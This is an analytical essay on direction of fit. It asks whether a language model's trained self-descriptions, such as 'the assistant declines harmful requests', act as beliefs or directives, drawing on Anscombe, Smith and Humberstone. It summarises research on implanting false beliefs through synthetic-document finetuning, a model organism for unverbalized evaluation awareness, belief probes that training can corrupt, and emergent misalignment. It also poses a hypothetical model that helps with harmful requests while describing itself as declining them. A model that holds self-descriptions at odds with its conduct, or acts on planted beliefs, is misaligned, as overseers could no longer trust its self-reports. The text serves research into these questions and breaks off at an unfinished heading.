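# Direction of fit for a language model's beliefs about its own conduct

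## What direction of fit is, and why a model's self-descriptions raise the question

A developer can train a language model, an AI system that learns to continue text, on the sentence "The assistant declines harmful requests" or on thousands of documents that imply it. Suppose a user then asks the trained model for help with something harmful, and the model helps. The model's conduct does not match the sentence. One might conclude that the model learned a false belief about itself, which it ought to correct, or that it learned an instruction and failed to follow it.

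These two diagnoses differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which concerns whether the mental state or the world should change, or does change, when the two disagree. A belief has mind-to-world fit. Someone who believes a shop is open drops the belief on finding it shut. A desire has world-to-mind fit. Someone who wants a window open and finds it shut opens it. The question hardly arises for most of what a language model learns, since the model can't change facts such as the height of Everest. But a self-description, meaning a sentence about how the model or the assistant character it plays behaves, is about something the model produces afresh with every answer. The sentence may be true because the model has learned a fact about its behavior, or because the model has made it true by behaving that way. This report uses "self-descriptive state" as a neutral term for whatever training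 on such a sentence leaves in the model.

### Two lists with the same words

The example behind the idea comes from section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Frost (2012) quotes the passage in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists may match word for word. If the man's list includes "butter" but he comes home with margarine, and nothing else has gone wrong, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe imagines his wife pointing it out, and remarks that he would hardly cry "What a mistake!" and change the word on his list to "margarine". But if the detective wrote "butter", the detective should change the word.

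A shopping list stands in the same relation to the groceries whether the man wrote it to express his intention or his wife wrote it as an order. Somebody who found the shopping list and a record of what was bought in a drawer could not tell from the words which was which. They would have to know how people used each list, in particular what they did when it didn't match the basket. Grammar is a poor guide too. "The assistant declines harmful requests" has the form of a report, but so does the instruction "Staff wash their hands before returning to work" on the wall of a restaurant kitchen.

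Anscombe's subject was practical knowledge, not the classification of mental states. Practical knowledge is the knowledge a person has of what he is intentionally doing, which he does not get by watching himself. A man on his way to the window can say that he is opening it without first looking. *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2010) notes that she introduces this notion directly after the shopping list, to correct what she calls an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", on which the facts come first and knowledge has to follow them. Practical knowledge is instead "the cause of what it understands". Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, takes "cause" in a special sense, in which the agent's own conception of what he is doing helps to settle which action it is. If someone is asked why he is sawing a plank and can truthfully answer "I did not know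 I was doing that", he is not sawing it intentionally.

*Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* finds the shopping list most relevant to knowing what one is going to do, and less so to knowing what one is doing now. This limitation matters little for a model's self-descriptions, which are largely about what the model will do when a request arrives. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, quotes Anscombe's remark that an expression of intention is a kind of prediction, but what justifies it, if anything does, is a reason to act and not evidence that it will come true. "I am going to buy butter" is a prediction based on a decision, while a doctor's "he is going to be sick" is based on evidence. A model's "I will decline" could be either kind of prediction.

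Later writers took something simpler from the example. *The Rational Significance of Desire* (Archer 2013) explains that the contrast began with words, a list and a record, but carried over to attitudes because the man's own list expresses an intention. Philosophers of mind then applied it to belief and desire. On the usual reading, a mismatch counts against the belief in one case and against the world in the other. Frost thinks later writers went wrong here, and argues that Anscombe never held a theory of direction of fit at all. According to Frost, the two directions are supposed to be one relation read forwards and backwards, but they are not, because what goes wrong in the shop is a performance, which is an event, so the proper counterpart of a false belief is a botched action, not a desire. The objection has some force, since nobody would say that the man's wish for butter was incorrect,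 or that the margarine was. But the difference between the shopper and the detective still needs explaining, and much of the later work can be seen as an attempt to explain it without relying on the word "mistake". Michael Smith, for instance, looks to what a state tends to do when its content appears to be false.

Much of the interest in the distinction comes from the Humean view of motivation, named after David Hume, on which a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Action also requires a desire, and the belief only guides the agent toward what it wants. If that is right, learning a fact about itself would not be enough to make a model behave accordingly, and any resulting change in its conduct would have to be explained partly by a desire.

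### How a description gets into a model

Developers train a model in stages, and a description of its conduct can enter at more than one of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) outlines these stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and web forums. Predicting the next line of a worked sum takes some grasp of arithmetic, so the model learns more than style. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. They do this partly with demonstrations, which are examples of the conduct itself, such as a transcript in which the Assistant turns down a harmful request, and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the better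 replies.

Developers can also add a stage in between, called midtraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss its "spec", the developer's written account of how the model should behave, before training it on demonstrations of that behavior. Because the two steps are separate, researchers can train one model on only the documents and another on only the demonstrations, then compare the results.

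The documents usually come from synthetic document finetuning, where finetuning means further training of an existing model. The researcher picks a claim, has a language model write many articles, reports and similar texts that all imply it, and trains the target model on them as though they were more pretraining text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the method to claims about a model's own output, aiming to get the model to produce a certain marker in its writing. The process starts with a description of a fictional setting, summarized as 11 key facts. The writing model generates 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in total, then writes between one and ten documents per idea. The target model trains on the full set once, learning to predict each next token (a word or part of a word), which is also how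 it learned geography.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models hold such implanted claims, suggests that the documents work mainly by being consistent with one another and clearly reinforcing the claim. Realism mattered much less. In the experiments, a model revised finished sets of documents one feature at a time. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, but putting technical language into layman's terms weakened the belief somewhat.

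When Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does. This definition is sensible for facts about the outside world. A model that fixes code or estimates a quantity in a way that only makes sense if the fact is true has done much of what we would ask of a believer. But the definition doesn't work for self-descriptions. A model that behaves as if "the assistant declines harmful requests" were true will decline them, and so will a model that takes the sentence as an order. Declining therefore doesn't show whether the model believes the sentence or is obeying it.

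A model's self-description could be about the language model or about the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues distinguish. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to write many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, in whose voice the model answers users. This would explain why a description can alter conduct. Documents about the Assistant are evidence about a character, and the model draws on that evidence when it writes the character's next line, much as a novelist would draw on the character's biography. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and whether there is any source of agency outside the persona. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's text on the character it intends its assistant to have. Afterwards the models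 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Such a model may have learned a good deal about Claude without taking all of it to be about itself.

A description can also reach a model without training, through the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that tells the model who it is or how to act. The system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and it affects only the conversations that include it. People routinely blur descriptions and instructions in system prompts. Kutasov and colleagues, wanting more transparent answers, inserted the line "You prioritize operating transparently", which is grammatically a description but was used as an instruction. A model can also mistake a statement of fact for an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact placed in the prompt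 before its document. They hoped the model would treat any new fact in that position as something it knew, but it sometimes treated the fact as an instruction and wrote things like "the provided facts state that..." before going along with it.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the wording of the training documents, using statements of what Anthropic wants from Claude, reports of how Claude usually behaves in practice, and statements of Claude's own preferences. These correspond closely to the wife's order, the detective's record and the man's own list. But these comparisons describe the documents, and training a model on documents in the detective's style need not give it beliefs that function like the detective's record.

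### Four candidate answers

What might the training leave? We can imagine that the earlier model, which learned "the assistant declines harmful requests" and then helped with one, has the transcript of its lapse.

The model may hold its belief that the assistant declines as a record, learned in the same way as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Enough transcripts of the assistant helping would then lead it to revise that belief. The record would not itself cause refusals. If the model does usually refuse, the refusals have some other source, perhaps the demonstrations in post-training. A developer who rewrote the descriptions in the hope of better conduct would change only what the model believes about its conduct.

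The model may hold a directive. After the lapse, it would then keep the description and change its conduct, declining the next such request. The training sentence was in the indicative, but an indicative sentence can still be a directive, as the notice in the restaurant kitchen shows.

A third possibility is that a single state both records that the assistant declines and moves it to decline. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a besire. Anscombe's practical knowledge may look like a precedent, since it is knowledge that helps make its object what it is. But when the assistant lapses and fails to decline, the evidence is a reason to revise a record and not a reason to revise a directive. Philosophers disagree about whether a single state could survive this conflict.

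Or the state may be a belief that affects conduct only in combination with a separate desire. Imagine that a second man finds the detective's notebook in a café and buys the groceries listed in it because he wants them. The notebook is still a record of what the first man bought, and if it lists butter where he bought margarine, it is still wrong. A model might likewise believe that the assistant declines harmful requests and also have a standing tendency to act as the assistant would. The account that Marks and colleagues give fits this arrangement best, provided that a tendency to stay in character counts as a desire, which a Humean could dispute. Nobody could distinguish this arrangement from a directive by the refusals alone. The two differ only if the model can lose the desire to act as described while keeping the belief. It would then still describe the assistant, correctly or not,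 as declining harmful requests, but it would no longer have the desire that made it decline them.

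## Choosing a criterion: Smith's dispositional test and its rivals

To decide between these four answers, we need a way to tell a record from a directive that doesn't rely on how either is worded. Smith offered one in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and restated it with a small but important change in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He defined belief and desire as part of an argument that nobody acts without a desire, but one can accept the definitions while doubting the argument.

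### Smith's argument

The argument is about motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acted, whether or not the action was a good idea. On the Humean view, which Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, sets out in Smith's own terms, such a reason always pairs a desire with a belief. A person's motivating reason to do φ consists of a desire to do some ψ and a belief that by doing φ she would do ψ, where the two are suitably related. If a woman fills the kettle in order to make tea, φ is filling the kettle and ψ is making tea. Smith derives the need for a desire from three premises:

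1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

If all three are true, anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. The belief about means then connects that desire to the particular action.

Proctor agrees that people act for purposes, but warns against taking "goal" to mean an outcome that the person is trying to produce. Someone who keeps a promise because she made it may not be trying to produce any further outcome. The warning is fair, but it doesn't defeat the argument if "goal" just means "purpose". The argument depends mostly on the claim that only desires are states the world must fit, and nobody can assess that claim without knowing what "must fit" means.

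Smith inherited the metaphor Mark Platts used in 1979, when he wrote that beliefs "aim at the true" while desires "aim at realisation". As Proctor observes, mental states can't literally aim at anything, and the world has no duty to match what people want. The metaphor also doesn't help in disputed cases, because if we don't know whether a model's self-descriptive state is a belief or a desire, we don't know what it "aims at" either.

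Smith replaced the metaphor with a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) quotes the 1987 version. On this version, a belief that p tends not to survive "a perception that not p", while a desire that p tends to last through it and disposes the subject to make p true. So if a model has seen the assistant help with harmful requests, a belief that the assistant declines them should tend to disappear, while a desire that it decline them should tend to persist and lead to refusals.

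Smith's test rests on a general view of desire that he took from David Hume, who thought that we know the calmer passions more by their effects than by how they feel. On this view, to desire something is to have a set of dispositions to act differently in different circumstances, depending on what else one wants and how one thinks one can get it. A person can therefore have a desire without any particular feeling, and can be wrong about what she desires. This is convenient for studying a language model, because we don't have to settle whether the model feels anything, and we can treat its statements about its own wants as evidence without assuming they are true.

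Even a very simple machine can meet such a definition. *direction of fit*, a forum post, describes a robot that shakes hands with people, starting from a prior, or initial expectation, about the handshake. A single parameter determines how far the robot updates that prior. If the parameter is high, the robot updates completely and its handshake is weak and passive, so the prior works as a belief. If the parameter is low, the robot doesn't update and grips firmly to make the handshake match the prior, which then works as a desire. Presumably the parameter could also take values in between, so that the robot would partly update the prior and partly force the handshake to match it. Smith's definition in terms of tendencies doesn't rule out such mixed cases, and a trained model may well be one.

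Bromwich adds that a belief also disposes people to act, but to act as if its content were true, whereas a desire disposes them to make it true. Her example is a researcher who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. We would expect the researcher to agree when a colleague says so, to infer that some marine turtles are at risk, and to be surprised by an article that says otherwise, but not to try to endanger turtles. For "the assistant declines harmful requests", acting as if the sentence were true and making it true are the same behavior, so the informative part of Smith's definition is what happens after the model has found that the sentence is false.

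### Beliefs that stay and desires that fade

Critics have found many beliefs and desires that don't behave as Smith's definition requires. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, mentions a person on a high place who still believes he will fall, although he can see that the railing is solid, and delusional patients whose beliefs resist correction. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, add Fred, who sees black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will not rain. It would be odd to classify Fred's conviction as a desire for dry weather rather than a belief.

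Law's example of a desire that fades comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women knew health care was less available to them and had adapted their preferences accordingly. If so, a desire for good care disappeared because it was not going to be met. Sobel and Copp give the example of Sue, a fair-weather fan who wants the 49ers to win until they begin to lose, and then wants some other team to win.

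Smith can respond to each of these. He offered his definition "very roughly" and as one part of a larger account of what beliefs and desires do, so a state that fails on this point may still count as a belief or a desire in other ways. He also suggested looking at betting behavior, since someone who desires p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers p as a prize. In Sen's case, the test would be whether the women would take a ticket for a chance of good care. If they would, they still want it and have only stopped expecting it. If they wouldn't, Smith could reply that they had learned both that their desire was unmet and that it would stay unmet, and that his definition concerns only the first discovery.

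The lottery example is less helpful in Sue's case because, as Sobel and Copp point out, she wants her team to win a contest, and nobody can award that kind of victory as a prize. I think Sue does have a desire that fails Smith's test. But we recognize it as a desire because she is also disposed to cheer, buy tickets and enjoy the touchdowns. Her case is a good reason to consider more than one kind of behavior before classifying a state, but not to stop considering behavior.

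Law argues that "tends to" in Smith's test can't mean "usually". If only most beliefs gave way to contrary perceptions, something else would have to make the exceptions beliefs, and that would be the real definition. So Smith must mean that every belief is disposed to give way, even if other conditions sometimes prevent it from doing so. Similarly, sugar is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with sugar.

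Law doesn't think this rescues the definition. He imagines drawing two parallel lines on a board, measuring them to make sure they are equal, and then adding the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. He now has a perception that the lines are unequal, but his belief that they are equal doesn't weaken. Sobel and Copp give the example of apparent puddles on a hot, dry road, which have no tendency to make an experienced driver think the road is wet.

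Smith's best answer is that the measurement keeps Law's belief from changing, as saturation keeps the sugar from dissolving. If Law had only guessed that the lines were equal, the look of them would probably have changed his mind, and a driver new to hot roads may well brake for what looks like a puddle. But Proctor uses an example from the literature on dispositions to show a problem with this answer. A glass wrapped in bubble wrap is still fragile, although it won't break when dropped. There is no complete list of the things that can mask a disposition, and if we say only that the glass would break "other things being equal", we may only be saying that it would break unless it didn't. A person can even mask his own dispositions. Proctor gives the example of a husband who is attracted by the idea of an affair but whom nothing could induce to have one.

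The claim is empty, however, only if we name the mask after the fact, to explain away a failure. Someone who suspects in advance that the measurement is protecting the belief can remove the measurement and look again. With people this is often impossible, because a person who has seen the evidence can't unsee it. But a developer can save a copy of a model's parameters, show the model some evidence, and then restart from that copy with the suspected mask removed. This also helps with a doubt that Proctor takes from Russ Shafer-Landau, about whether an individual belief can have a tendency at all. An experimenter can show the same evidence to a stored model a thousand times, starting from the same copy each time, and count how often the description gives way, whereas a person can see that evidence for the first time only once.

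Proctor raises another difficulty, which more trials reduce but don't remove. Any number of actions could quench someone's thirst in one situation or another, but a person has a limited number of dispositions, so it is hard to see how these could settle exactly what the desire is for. Smith holds that a desire's role fixes its content, and Proctor, following Alexander Miller, replies that Smith isn't entitled to assume this. Suppose a model starts declining requests after it sees transcripts of its lapses. It may have a directive to decline harmful requests, to decline requests that resemble those in the transcripts, or to do the opposite of whatever someone has just complained about. Smith's test could show that the model has some directive without showing which one, and only testing the model on a wide range of requests would narrow down the possibilities.

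### Is the perception already a belief?

Sobel and Copp's main objection is that Smith's definition may be circular. He defines beliefs and desires by how they respond to a perception that not p. But we wouldn't say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believed it was, so the 1987 wording uses belief to define belief.

In *The Moral Problem* Smith wrote instead of "a perception with the content that not p". This avoids the circle, because a perception need not involve a belief. A driver can see puddles on the road and take them for an illusion. But then the perception doesn't tend to change what the driver believes, since an appearance does that only if the person trusts it. Sobel and Copp consider two repairs. The first requires the person to regard the perception as evidence, but that judgment is itself a belief, so the circle returns. The second allows any kind of state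 with the content that not p, but then the test misclassifies things. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to end an intention to visit, so the test would count the intention as a belief. A settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to end the desire to see it, so the test would count that desire as a belief too. They conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a suggestive metaphor.

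Lloyd Humberstone interprets Smith as not trying to analyze belief from scratch, which would make the circularity harmless. Sobel and Copp reject this reading because Smith presents his view as an answer to the question "What is a desire?" I think a better defense of Smith is to define the states together. The rules of chess explain each piece partly by what it can do to the others, and this isn't considered a flaw. One could likewise describe a network of states, including perceptions, beliefs and desires, by how they affect each other and behavior. Sobel and Copp allow that such an account might succeed if it is "more ramified and subtle" than a single contrast in direction of fit. Smith acknowledges in a footnote that beliefs and desires differ in other ways too.

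That defense gives up on defining belief by direction of fit alone. This matters little for judging a model, since we want to classify one doubtful state and can take other states for granted. We do need to know that the model has taken in the contrary evidence. But that evidence is a transcript of what the assistant did yesterday, which the model can no longer change, so we can check as we would for any other fact about the outside world, for instance by asking the model how many of the requests the assistant declined. We can then ask what happens to the general description and to later conduct. This procedure assumes that the model can have a belief about a transcript, but not that its self-descriptive state is a belief.

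### What remains of the argument

Mary Clayton Coleman (2008), in *Directions of Fit and the Humean Theory of Motivation*, does not think any of this is enough to save Smith's conclusion. She objects that no single conception of direction of fit supports every stage of his defense. Such a problem could arise with the phrase "a state that the world must fit", which has to mean the same thing when Smith says that anyone with a goal is in such a state and when he says that only desires are such states. If it means any state that endures and prompts action, then plausibly everyone with a goal has one, but we still need a reason to think that a belief, such as the belief that one ought to keep a promise, could never be a state of that kind. If it means a desire in the everyday sense, it is no longer obvious that someone who goes to a dull meeting out of duty has one.

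Proctor finds a similar split within the definition. He thinks the claim about beliefs makes sense only as a claim about what people have reason to revise, while the claim about desires is about what people are disposed to do. Following G. F. Schueler, he also argues that anyone describing what beliefs and desires do must first decide whether moral beliefs motivate people on their own, so the description can't be used to prove that they don't.

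Smith's best reply comes elsewhere in his footnote, where he recommends dropping talk of direction of fit when it becomes too loose and speaking directly about patterns of dispositions. This keeps the definition usable, but I don't think it saves the argument, because listing dispositions doesn't show that the ones typical of belief can never come with the power to move someone. A model that declines harmful requests after training on a description may have a separate desire that helps the description produce the refusals, but we can't assume this from Smith's argument and have to test it by experiment.

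### Humberstone's background intentions

Humberstone offered a different criterion in *Direction of Fit* (1992). He looked for the difference between belief and desire in a second state that accompanies each of them, an intention in the background about the belief or the desire itself. Writing Bp for "I believe that p" and Wp for "I want p", and reading the stroke as "given that", he distinguished

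- for a belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- for a desire: Intend (p / Wp)

Someone who believes p intends not to believe it, given that p is false, while someone who desires p intends that p come about, given that she desires it.

The stroke marks a conditional intention, which differs from an intention to make an ordinary "if" sentence true. Suppose a man believes that the garden gate is shut, and intends it to be true that if the gate is open, he doesn't believe it is shut. He could fulfil this intention by giving up the belief when he finds the gate open, or by going out to shut the gate. If his intention is instead conditional on the gate's being open, he treats the open gate as settled and can fulfil the intention only by giving up the belief. The difference matters a great deal for a self-description, since the model can always make the sentence true by behaving differently.

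Humberstone's account explains why a false belief seems like a failure to the believer, since she was trying not to have one. But it also ties desire to intention, and a smoker who wishes he didn't want a cigarette still wants one, even if he has no intention of smoking it. Humberstone conceded that "intention" might be too strong a word, but didn't supply a better one. An intention is also a state that the world is supposed to fit, so his account explains direction of fit in terms of a state that already has one.

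To meet this criterion, a language model would need second-order intentions. It would have to represent its description of the assistant as something it believes, or its wish to decline as something it wants, and have an intention about that belief or desire. We would need some other criterion before we could use the most obvious evidence for such intentions, which is what the model says. If it says "I try to keep my account of myself accurate", it has produced another self-description, which it may have learned from documents just as it learned that the assistant declines harmful requests. We would have to know whether this sentence expresses an intention or merely reports one before we could use it to classify the original self-description.

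### What ought to change

The other rival is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to happen when a state and the world don't match. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, holds that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, whereas desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's "unashamedly normative" definition of desire. On this definition, a state with the content P is a desire that P if, when P is false, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make P true. A subjective reason is, roughly, one that depends on the owner's outlook and not on how things really are.

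The normative reading handles many of the awkward cases. Fred's belief about the weather ought to give way, even though it doesn't. Law, looking at the lines he has measured, ought to go on believing that they are equal. He therefore suggests that beliefs ought to give way only to perceptions that are accurate, or that we have no independent reason to doubt, and remarks that this is the familiar advice to proportion belief to the evidence. Smith avoided normative language because he wanted to use belief and desire to explain what normative judgments are, which would be circular if he had already used norms to explain belief and desire. Someone who only wants to classify a model's states doesn't face this problem. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) recommends that Humeans adopt the normative reading anyway, but warns that Kantians could accept it just as easily,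 so it would no longer favor Hume's view of motivation.

Sobel and Copp have two objections to normative accounts. First, if the norm is that one should hold a belief only when it is true, but may properly have a desire that is not satisfied, we must already know which states can be true and which can only be satisfied. If the norm instead relates beliefs to perceptions, we again have to say what a perception is. Second, they think normative accounts get the explanation backwards. A state ought to follow the evidence because it is a belief, just as a killing is wrong because of what happened, and we don't explain what happened by saying that it was wrong. Gregory defends his account against two of their objections, and the dispute about people remains open. For language models, I find the point about explanation persuasive, because we want to know what sort of state training left, and we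 can't learn that from a rule about how the model should treat it.

It is also unclear whose rule it would be. On Gregory's definition the reason belongs to whoever has the desire, so the model would have to be capable of having reasons, which is at least as controversial as whether it has desires. If the rule is the developer's instead, a developer who wants refusals will count every lapse as a fault in the model's conduct, never in the description. But the developer would do this whatever training had left in the model, just as the shopper's wife could declare the detective's notebook to be her shopping list without getting the detective to buy anything on it.

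Different norms can also apply to the same state. Law imagines that someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. The evidence is a reason to drop the belief, but the money is a reason to keep it. A model's false belief that it declines harmful requests could be in a similar position if it made the model safer, because the developer would have good reason to leave it alone despite the evidence against it. The question of what ought to change would then have two answers, and neither would show whether the state was a record or a directive.

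### The working criterion

Smith's dispositional test is the best of the three for judging a model, even though Sobel and Copp's objections to it as a complete definition of belief and desire seem to me largely correct. It depends only on what the model would say and do if the evidence were different, which experimenters can check by changing the evidence. Humberstone's criterion requires them to find intentions first, and Gregory's requires them to settle whether a model has reasons. The dispositional test can also turn out either way, regardless of what the developer hoped for.

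The normative question is still useful as a check on the evidence. Suppose a model reads fifty transcripts in which the assistant helped with harmful requests, but keeps describing the assistant as one that declines, and keeps helping. The state behind the description has neither changed to match the transcripts, as a belief should, nor changed the model's conduct, as a desire should. We can then ask whether the transcripts should have changed a sound belief. If they were genuine and typical, they should have, and the model may simply have a stubborn belief, like Fred's about the rain. If the model had good grounds to think they were forged, even a sound belief would have survived, so the trial is not evidence about direction of fit. The same caution applies when the description survives and conduct improves, since a model can hold a sound belief about itself, distrust the transcripts, and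 behave better for some other reason. This is the ordinary norm of fitting belief to evidence, and an experimenter can apply it without consulting the developer's wishes or deciding whether the model has reasons of its own.

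## Setting up the test: the state, the conduct and the contrary evidence

Smith's test starts with a state whose content we know and looks at what happens to the state when that content appears to be false. We can usually assume that a person has such a state. But a language model that answers "I decline harmful requests" may only have a habit of producing that sentence, and such a habit has no direction of fit. An experimenter therefore has to check first that the state exists, then decide what counts as the conduct it describes and what counts as evidence that the description is false.

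### Is there a state to classify?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, don't work on a model that can't receive money and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and edit every number the model computes. One common instrument is a probe, a small separate program used to estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true from its activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text).

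The conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means that what the probe finds is mostly correct on matters where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence means that it stays consistent when sentences are negated, combined or reworded. Uniformity means that the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the model draws on the representation when it works out what to write. All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein show that any one of them can easily mislead without the others. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone can also mislead, because "most Westerners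 believe this" can be about as consistent a property of sentences as "this is true".

Two of these conditions, accuracy and use, are harder to apply to a self-description. If a model has a directive to decline and obeys it, "the assistant declines" will be as accurate as any good record, so we can't use accuracy to tell a directive from a record. The use condition is hard to apply because Herrmann and Levinstein require the model to use the representation in a role appropriate for belief, and whether a self-descriptive state has that role is what we want to find out. Coherence and uniformity are more helpful because we can test them without first deciding the state's direction of fit. We can check whether a model that describes the assistant as declining also denies that the assistant helps, across several wordings and kinds of request.

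Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to measure coherence from the outside. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and put 16 different prompts to the model about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, was the model's degree of belief, and that for a yes-or-no decision j

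logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),

where logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)). Here α_j sets how readily that prompt gets a yes, and β_j how sharply the answer depends on the belief. If models had no consistent view of the patient, no single z could predict their answers. For highly capable models, a z inferred from one group of answers ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

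This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models have about patients. One could apply the same method to a self-description by inferring z from the answers to some questions about the assistant and using it to predict the answers to others. The model's own refusals would have to be excluded from the inference, because otherwise a directive that produced both the refusals and the answers would look like a well-organized belief.

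### How firmly the model holds it

A coherent state might still be shallow. *Believe It or Not* measures depth by generality, robustness and internal representation. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a version of Meta's Llama model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F. To test generality, they had the model write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, or had a second model argue with it. To test internal representation, they trained probes to see whether the implanted claim looked like a true one in the model's activations. Models given the claim only in their prompt used it in their work but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, unless it contradicted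 basic knowledge, as "gravity follows an inverse cube law" does.

The generality test can distinguish believing a self-description from obeying it. For example, a model that predicts a company will receive many complaints about refusals is using the content of "the assistant declines harmful requests" in a task where it has nothing to decline.

Robustness is mostly compatible with Smith's definition, on which a belief tends to give way to contrary evidence. A model scores well on robustness by holding its position under argument, and arguing that the model is wrong does not show it contrary evidence. A sound belief about the assistant could survive an hour of argument and still give way to fifty transcripts that contradict it. But a directive would survive the argument too, so a high robustness score shows that there is a state to classify, but not whether it is a belief or a directive.

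These measures also lose much of their value once someone trains a model to pass them. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model when it acted on a false fact in its prompt and didn't mention the fact's source, and its scores rose. They warn that this training made the scores harder to trust, so they also checked the model's activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". Developers who reward an assistant for giving the right answers about itself create the same problem.

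A model can also make a claim because the character it is playing would make it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this with 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, it used two sets of claims now known to be false, on similar topics: claims the person would have believed and claims the person would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the model is only playing Darwin, it should assert the aether claim but still represent it as false.

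They induced the personas by prompting, by giving biographical examples in the conversation, by finetuning on 300 answers in character, and by Open Character Training, which trains the model on a short constitution for the character and then on the character's statements about itself. For comparison, they included models trained on bad medical advice that showed emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow narrow training. The table gives results for the largest model. The probe scale runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

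| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so small differences between it and the others mean little. The first row matters most here, because these models gave answers that fitted the persona to 98.4% of questions about who they were, but their representation of the facts hardly changed. When challenged about the aether, the model finetuned as Darwin withdrew its claim but stayed in character, saying it was no physicist and regretted having spoken with such certainty.

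An Assistant character would be expected to say "I decline harmful requests", so saying it is weak evidence that the model believes it. Sturgeon and colleagues distinguish saying a sentence from defending it, reasoning from it and representing it as true, and an experimenter should have evidence of more than saying before applying Smith's test. Probe scores alone aren't enough either. On some topics the misaligned models readily asserted false claims while the probe scores changed little, and the probe may track how plausible or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Probe scores and the persona's behavior did agree to some extent. The persona defended a statement about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below the average, and about 27% of the time when it was one above.

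Sturgeon and colleagues could compare Darwin's opinions with modern facts that the model had already learned, but a newly trained assistant has no comparable set of settled facts about itself. A probe that marks "the assistant declines" as true may therefore only reflect what people generally write about assistants.

### Does the test presuppose desires?

A model might have beliefs but no desires, in which case half of Smith's contrast would not apply to it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world but leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker's view that belief and desire are dispositions that come as a pair. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly holds that someone who defines these states by dispositions must look at all of an agent's dispositions together. In its example, an agent built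 around a language model has a written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and consults that goal when it makes plans.

Coding agents are stronger evidence of goal-directed behavior, since they break a task into steps, run tests and try again when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user supplies the goal, that many agents start each session without memories, and that a small change in wording can change what a model does. One reply is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own desires. Another is that one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior.

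We can run the test without settling whether a directive is a desire in the full sense, since we can identify a directive by its effects. But the suggestion about pleasing the user matters for the design, because a model that reads a transcript of its lapses may take the transcript as a complaint and improve for that reason.

### Fixing the conduct

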